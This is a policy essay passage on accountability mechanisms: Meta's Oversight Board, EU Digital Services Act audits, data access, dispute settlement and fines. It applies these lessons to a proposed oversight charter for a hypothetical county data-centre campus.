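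In 2023 users submitted nearly 400,000 appeals to the Board, which decided more than 50 cases and overturned Meta's original decision in about 90 per cent of them. The Board picks cases that look wrong or difficult, so this figure doesn't show how often Meta errs. It also includes "summary" decisions, in which Meta changed its mind after the Board selected the case. These corrections help the people concerned, but a body that hears about one appeal in 8,000 can't offer most users a remedy, and its influence depends on its recommendations.

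Meta's record of acting on the Oversight Board's recommendations is mixed. Since 2021 the Board has made 317 recommendations, and 74 per cent are "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does", according to its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*. That share includes work Meta says it was already doing, and recommendations can stay in progress for years. Meta's appendix for the second half of 2025 lists 89 recommendations, of which 21 (24 per cent) were complete, 49 were in progress, 17 were long-term and 2 will receive no further updates. The 24 per cent understates the Board's whole record, since the list covers only 89 of the 326 recommendations Meta had answered by then and probably omits many that it finished earlier.

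Some recommendations worked. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) describes how Meta began giving users clearer notice when it removed a post because a government had reported it as illegal. Meta now notifies users in close to 100 per cent of cases where it restricts content under local law. But this evidence comes from Meta, as does most of the evidence about its compliance.

The Board also has no say over when Meta rewrites its rules. In January 2025 the company ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its policy on hateful content, and the Board could only criticise the changes afterwards, in April. In October 2026 its co-chairs issued a non-binding statement in light of coming elections and Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account (Oversight Board, 2026).

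Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, which received $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The trust prevents Meta from stopping salaries after a ruling it dislikes, but when the money runs out, Meta decides whether to provide more. *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (The Star, 2025) reports that after the Board criticized Meta in April 2025, co-chair Paolo Carozza reassured a reporter that there was "no reason to think that Meta is soured on the board". A court does not depend on a company's goodwill in this way. The co-chairs have since joined the managers who set the Board's budget, which gives members more control over spending but perhaps also more reason to think about Meta's next payment.

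This adds to the case for endowing a data trust and suggests that an oversight body should help change the rules as well as apply them. A utility's owner could still reject a recommendation, but would have to give its reasons at a public hearing before a set date.

### Published figures that cannot be compared

Most of the newer evidence comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law about how online services treat content, products and users. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks their services create, publish regular reports, pay for a yearly audit, give researchers access to data and cooperate with outside appeal bodies.

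Before the law, companies decided what to publish and when. In 2021 Facebook held back its first report on widely viewed posts, in which the most-viewed link was a news story about a doctor who died after a coronavirus vaccination. It released the report after The New York Times revealed that it existed. Routine changes can also leave gaps. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) explains that when Meta moved to half-yearly reporting in 2026, Meta's figures on government requests for user data for late 2025 were delayed until the following half.

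A legal duty to report doesn't make the numbers comparable. Published figures on how often platforms make wrong decisions measure error in very different ways.

| Source of the figure | Decisions overturned | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms' own appeals | 30% | 165 million decisions that users appealed inside the company |
| Outside bodies, early 2025 | 52% | Closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok |
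| Appeals Centre Europe, reviewed cases | 59% | 2,907 decisions in which it saw the content |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions | 88% | 10,285 decisions, including those it made without seeing the content |
| User Rights | 84% | Concluded cases at a Berlin appeal body |

The upper two rows come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), and the others come from the appeal bodies. All the figures are true, so a platform could quote 30 per cent and a campaigner 88 per cent, and both would be citing official reports. Since July 2025 the EU has required platforms to collect their figures on a common template, which should make companies easier to compare but won't change which cases users choose to appeal.

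Water figures have the same weakness. Suppose the invented campus takes 2 million gallons a day from the county's supply and returns 500,000 as wastewater. The company can truthfully report that it uses 1.5 million. It can report less if it averages the campus with sites in cooler states, or gives a yearly average that hides higher use in August. A utility commission or county should set the definition, site, period and unit before the first report, and publish the meter readings beside the total.

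*What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that the Commission has begun to reject risk assessments that are too general. The Chinese marketplace Temu relied on information about online shopping in general and did not examine whether its own recommendations promoted illegal products. The Commission provisionally called Meta's assessment of children under 13 on its services "incomplete and arbitrary". A campus's environmental study could fail in the same way if it described typical data centres and ignored the county's aquifer.

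### Auditors whom the platform pays

Under the DSA, a large platform hires an outside auditor each year to check its compliance with each of the law's obligations and publish an opinion with recommendations. Most platforms chose the big accounting firms. In the first round, Ernst & Young audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

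KPMG (2026), which itself audits platforms, reports that 79 per cent of opinions in the second round of audits were positive, up from 72 per cent, while negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. Yet Compact (2026) reports that 19 of the 23 services in that round received a negative overall opinion. Both can be right, because failing a single obligation makes the overall opinion negative, whereas KPMG's percentages evidently count obligations separately. A campus that passed 19 of 20 checks would score 95 per cent even if it had broken its noise limit and kept residents awake. A county should publish the result for each promise and never the average.

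The audit methods are a bigger problem. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined how auditors tested the rules on recommendations, advertising and children at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors used a standard borrowed from financial and business auditing. They read policies, interviewed managers, watched procedures and sometimes repeated a check, all at a single point in time. This works for a ledger, which stays the same from one day to the next, but a recommendation system changes with each user. The paper also cites earlier research in which TikTok explained 34 per cent of the videos it showed to certain accounts with the phrase "You commented on similar videos", though those accounts had never commented. An auditor who relied on these explanations would have judged the company using false information.

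They propose testing the system from outside, with simulated users whose age and interests the auditor controls. Outside testing is simpler at a campus, where an engineer can install a second water meter, or measure noise at 2 a.m. without telling the company.

Other reviews support the complaint about methods. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* reports that all eight platforms in one comparison passed the rule on disclosing influencers' paid posts, although their auditors interpreted the rule differently and tested it with different rigour. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined the audit reports of nineteen platforms and search engines and found significant difficulties in verifying the transparency figures.

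Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that FTI Consulting, the first auditor of Elon Musk's social network X, was unusually critical, including on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. X then hired a different firm, BDO. X may have had other reasons for the switch, and a new firm need not be lenient. But auditors now know that a platform can replace a critic. Solarova and colleagues call the resulting danger "audit capture", which resembles the regulatory capture that people suspected at Georgia's utility commission. An audited company can still pay for the audit if somebody else chooses the auditor, sets the questions and decides when to change firms.

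### Data access that a company can withdraw

CrowdTangle showed how public posts spread across Facebook and Instagram. Facebook bought the tool in 2016 and gave it free to many journalists and researchers. They used it to trace false rumours and to publish daily lists of the most popular links, which was less comfortable for the company. In March 2024 Meta announced that it would close CrowdTangle. The European Commission opened an investigation in April, partly because European elections were due in June and it saw no adequate replacement. For the elections, Meta then set up a live CrowdTangle display for each of the 27 EU countries. It closed the tool on 14 August, less than three months before the American presidential election.

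Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, which has some data that CrowdTangle lacked. The company says it expanded researchers' access in late 2025, but users have to apply, and most news organisations don't qualify. Meta had voluntarily provided CrowdTangle for free, so it could choose who kept access and when access ended.

Article 40 of the DSA replaces some of that discretion with a right. One part entitles eligible researchers to data that is already public on the platform. Another, which researchers have been able to use since October 2025, covers internal data, and works in steps:

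1. A researcher applies to the national regulator, usually where the platform has its EU headquarters. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose funding and show how he or she will protect the data.
2. If the regulator approves the project, which must concern risks to the public in the EU, it sends the platform a reasoned request.
3. The platform has 15 days to object, on two grounds only: it doesn't have the data, or access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.
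4. An objecting platform must propose another way to provide the data, and the regulator decides.

Trade secrets can justify changing how researchers see the data, for instance by having them view it in a secure room, rather than simply refusing access. A public body that owns AI infrastructure should accept the same procedure, since a county also has reasons to hide an idle machine or an unfair allocation of machine hours.

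A right to data does little if companies can make it impractical to use. X's terms forbade researchers from automatically collecting public posts, and its process for approving data access was slow. The Commission treated this obstruction as one of three breaches when it fined X in December 2025. Under a plan the Commission accepted in July 2026, X will let eligible researchers collect posts automatically, screen them faster and charge them nothing.

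### Appeals without the evidence

The DSA also lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform pays the costs and must engage in good faith, but it does not have to follow the decisions. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compared the results of the nine bodies certified at the time.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) has the fullest figures, covering the year to March 2026. People submitted more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 fell within the centre's remit. For each of these, the centre asks the platform for the disputed post or account. If it receives nothing within 30 days, it may decide in the user's favour by default. Defaults made up 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions, or 72 per cent. Platforms supplied evidence least often for account suspensions, where the centre saw it in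 fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible complaints.

Some of the failure to share evidence is probably due to confusion. Platforms told the centre that they could not locate certain content, and the two sides are negotiating common standards with regulators. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reported in 2025 that YouTube had at first sent the centre nothing, so the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. YouTube has since sent its first cases. But a platform that withholds evidence faces few consequences. The user is told they have won, but the account stays suspended unless the company chooses to restore it.

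Platforms differ widely in how often they comply. At User Rights, the final outcome matched the body's position in nearly 90 per cent of TikTok cases and about 13 per cent of Meta's. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, which earns fees from disputes and has an interest in showing that its decisions matter. That might be a reason to doubt its finding that the platform's decision was unjustified in 84 per cent of cases, but it is less clear why it would bias the gap between two companies subject to the same law.

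The default is a good idea, but it has no consequence attached. Suppose the hypothetical county's public computing scheme refuses a hospital team's request for machine time, and the team appeals. If the scheme's managers don't send the file within 30 days, the team should get the hours it asked for, which would give the managers a reason to send it on time.

### Fines from December 2025

On 5 December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, and two larger fines followed. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, summarises X's breaches: a paid blue checkmark that misled users, an unreliable archive of advertisements, and the obstruction of researchers.

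| Company | Fine | Main breach | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €120 million, December 2025 | Transparency and researchers' access | Court challenge, action plan accepted in July 2026 |
| Temu | €200 million, first half of 2026 | Generic risk assessment | Action plan accepted in October 2026 |
| AliExpress | €550 million, July 2026 | Failure to assess and reduce the sale of illegal products | Order to change, with further penalties possible |

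The legal maximum fine is 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Startmag's *Why the EU is punishing the Chinese AliExpress with a huge fine* puts the 2025 revenue of AliExpress's parent, Alibaba, at €122 billion. Six per cent of that would be €7.3 billion, but AliExpress's fine, the largest so far, is only 0.45 per cent. A small fine can still work if it comes with an order to change and the threat of a larger one, so time is a more telling measure than the size of the fine.

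The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and decided it two years later (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). X has until January 2027 under the plan to correct the transparency breaches. Researchers will therefore have waited more than three years, about nine times as long as xAI took to build its Memphis data centre. *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (Lewis Silkin, 2026) explains why even the end of the process is slow. Temu had until 28 August to propose a plan, a board of national regulators then had a month to comment, and the Commission had another month to decide.

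National regulators can also be stricter than the Commission. Their board judged X's plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit the changes. The Commission accepted the plan anyway and added clarifications (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). In September the United States asked an EU court for permission to intervene on X's side (BNN Bloomberg, *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine after U.S. seeks to join*, 2026). Whether or not that affected the Commission's choices, a county that penalised a hyperscaler could face a more powerful government that supports the company too.

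The other weakness is that companies can keep reporting the same unsolved problem. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through four annual assessments. Meta can still contest the finding. If it stands, Meta will have recorded the same problem four times with no penalty in between. A better rule for a utility would impose a penalty the second time it reports the same unsolved problem, without waiting for an investigation.

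### Where the comparison breaks

Someone who dislikes a platform's terms can delete the account in minutes. She may lose contacts and photographs, but the platform also loses a user. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members of a failing organisation can leave or complain, and that the prospect of their leaving can make complaints more effective. Residents of a county mostly can't leave. If the campus lowers the value of a $300,000 house by a tenth, an owner who sells to escape the noise loses $30,000 and must also pay to move. She keeps paying for the utility's new power plant unless she moves outside its territory. The company behind the campus loses nothing when she leaves, because she was never its customer.

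This makes weak oversight more dangerous in a region than on a platform. Meta followed User Rights' decisions 13 per cent of the time even though its users were free to leave. A campus owner with no local customers has less to lose, so non-binding decisions would probably achieve even less.

In other respects a county is better placed. Its residents can meet, vote and sue, whereas the people affected by Facebook's terms are scattered over the world. The council can refuse the land before construction. Water and power use are also much easier to verify than the behaviour of a recommendation system. Measuring them doesn't restrict anyone's freedom of expression, so a county can impose firmer rules on them than a government should want over what people post.

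### A charter for the invented county

The invented county could set up one oversight board with authority over the campus's promises, the county's own computers, and complaints that the two data trusts have ignored their terms. The board's powers over the company would come from the development contract, which would avoid the legal uncertainty that surrounded Toronto's Urban Data Trust.

| Subject | Rule |
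|---|---|
| Appointment | Seven members serve a single six-year term, with staggered starts. Three are residents drawn by lot from volunteers, a state judge appoints three specialists in water, power and auditing, and the council names one. Members may not work for the company or its contractors in the three years before or after. |
| Funding | The company pays $37.5 million into an endowment before construction. At 4% it yields $1.5 million a year. |
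| Information | The company meters water and power at each building and lets the board read the meters. It has 15 days to answer a request and may object only because the data don't exist or need confidential handling. |
| Audit | The board chooses and pays the auditor, changes firms every four years, and publishes the result for each promise. |
| Appeal | Any resident may complain free of charge. The board decides within 60 days, and the complainant wins if the company or the county withholds the evidence. The decision binds both. |
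| Sanctions | Each missed target costs a fifth of that year's tax abatement. Missing data count as a missed target and add a daily charge. |
| Removal | Only a court may remove a member, for misconduct, a conflict of interest or repeated absence. |
| Expiry | The charter lapses after ten years unless voters renew it at a general election. The company's duties to meter and report last as long as the campus runs. |

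The endowment is under 0.2 per cent of the campus's $20 billion cost. The $1.5 million a year is about 1 per cent of the yearly abatement the board would supervise, though a company might call that sum excessive for one site.

The rules on removal give up some democratic control, because voters couldn't dismiss a member who was merely lazy. A recall election would allow that, but the company could then spend money against any member who had ruled against it, and $1 million spread over 23,000 voters is about $43 each. The charter instead requires members to explain their decisions every year at a public council hearing, with each vote and the reasons for it published beforehand. A resident whose complaint sat undecided after 60 days could take it to court. If the board proved useless, voters could let it lapse in the tenth year, and the council would then receive the company's data.

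A charter that lapses by default favours the company, much as low turnout favoured Facebook. Holding the vote at a general election reduces that risk but does not remove it. A board that continues until someone abolishes it would be better protected from the company, but harder to remove if it stopped doing its job.

### The company withholds its water and power data

Suppose the campus's first phase is running at 400 MW, 40 per cent of its eventual size. Its share of the water limit is 2 million gallons on the hottest day. In September the board asks for August's daily water use and hourly power use. The company sends a single yearly figure for all its data centres in the state and withholds the daily and hourly figures, claiming they are trade secrets.

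The objection has some merit for electricity, because hourly readings could show rivals when a large training run began and how busy the chips were. The company may therefore propose an alternative, and the board could reasonably agree to publish only monthly totals and each day's peak, and to review the hourly figures in confidence. The board would not depend on the company for those figures, because the electric utility has its own meter and the company agreed in the contract to let the utility release the readings to the board.

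Daily water use mostly reflects how hot it was. On the hottest day, the county's water main supplied 1.7 million gallons. The campus also has two wells that can together pump up to 600,000 gallons a day, but only the company has read their meters, so the board knows only that total use was between 1.7 and 2.3 million gallons. Whether the company broke its limit depends on the missing readings. Under the charter, the board must assume that the wells ran at full capacity, which puts total use at 2.3 million gallons, over the limit.

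At 40 per cent of full size, the abatement is worth about $56 million a year, so a missed target costs $11.2 million. The charge for withholding data is about $31,000 a day, which comes to the same amount over a year.

| What the company does | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|
| Sends the readings on time, within the limit | Nothing |
| Sends them 60 days late, within the limit | $1.8 million |
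| Sends them on time, over the limit | $11.2 million |
| Sends them 60 days late, over the limit | $13.0 million |
| Never sends them | $22.4 million |

The daily charge gives a company that used too much water a reason to report it. If missing data cost only as much as a missed target, the company would pay $11.2 million either way and could avoid bad publicity by withholding its readings. With the charge, sending the readings is cheaper on any day of the year. The penalty also exceeds the roughly $6 million the company would save in a year by not using recycled water at this stage.

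The company might sue, but the disputed $22.4 million would sit in an account that neither side controls, so the company could not keep the money during a long case. The council might prefer to drop the matter, since the campus funds much of its budget, but it could not do so alone. The abatement depends on the board's certificate, and the council nominates only one of the board's seven members.

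If the county caps the abatement at $700 million, it could lose this leverage within five years of full operation, because the board would have nothing left to withhold. A $56 million deposit, returned to the company when the campus closes, would cover a full year in which the company reported nothing while the campus ran at full size. The county would have to ask for the deposit before granting the rezoning.
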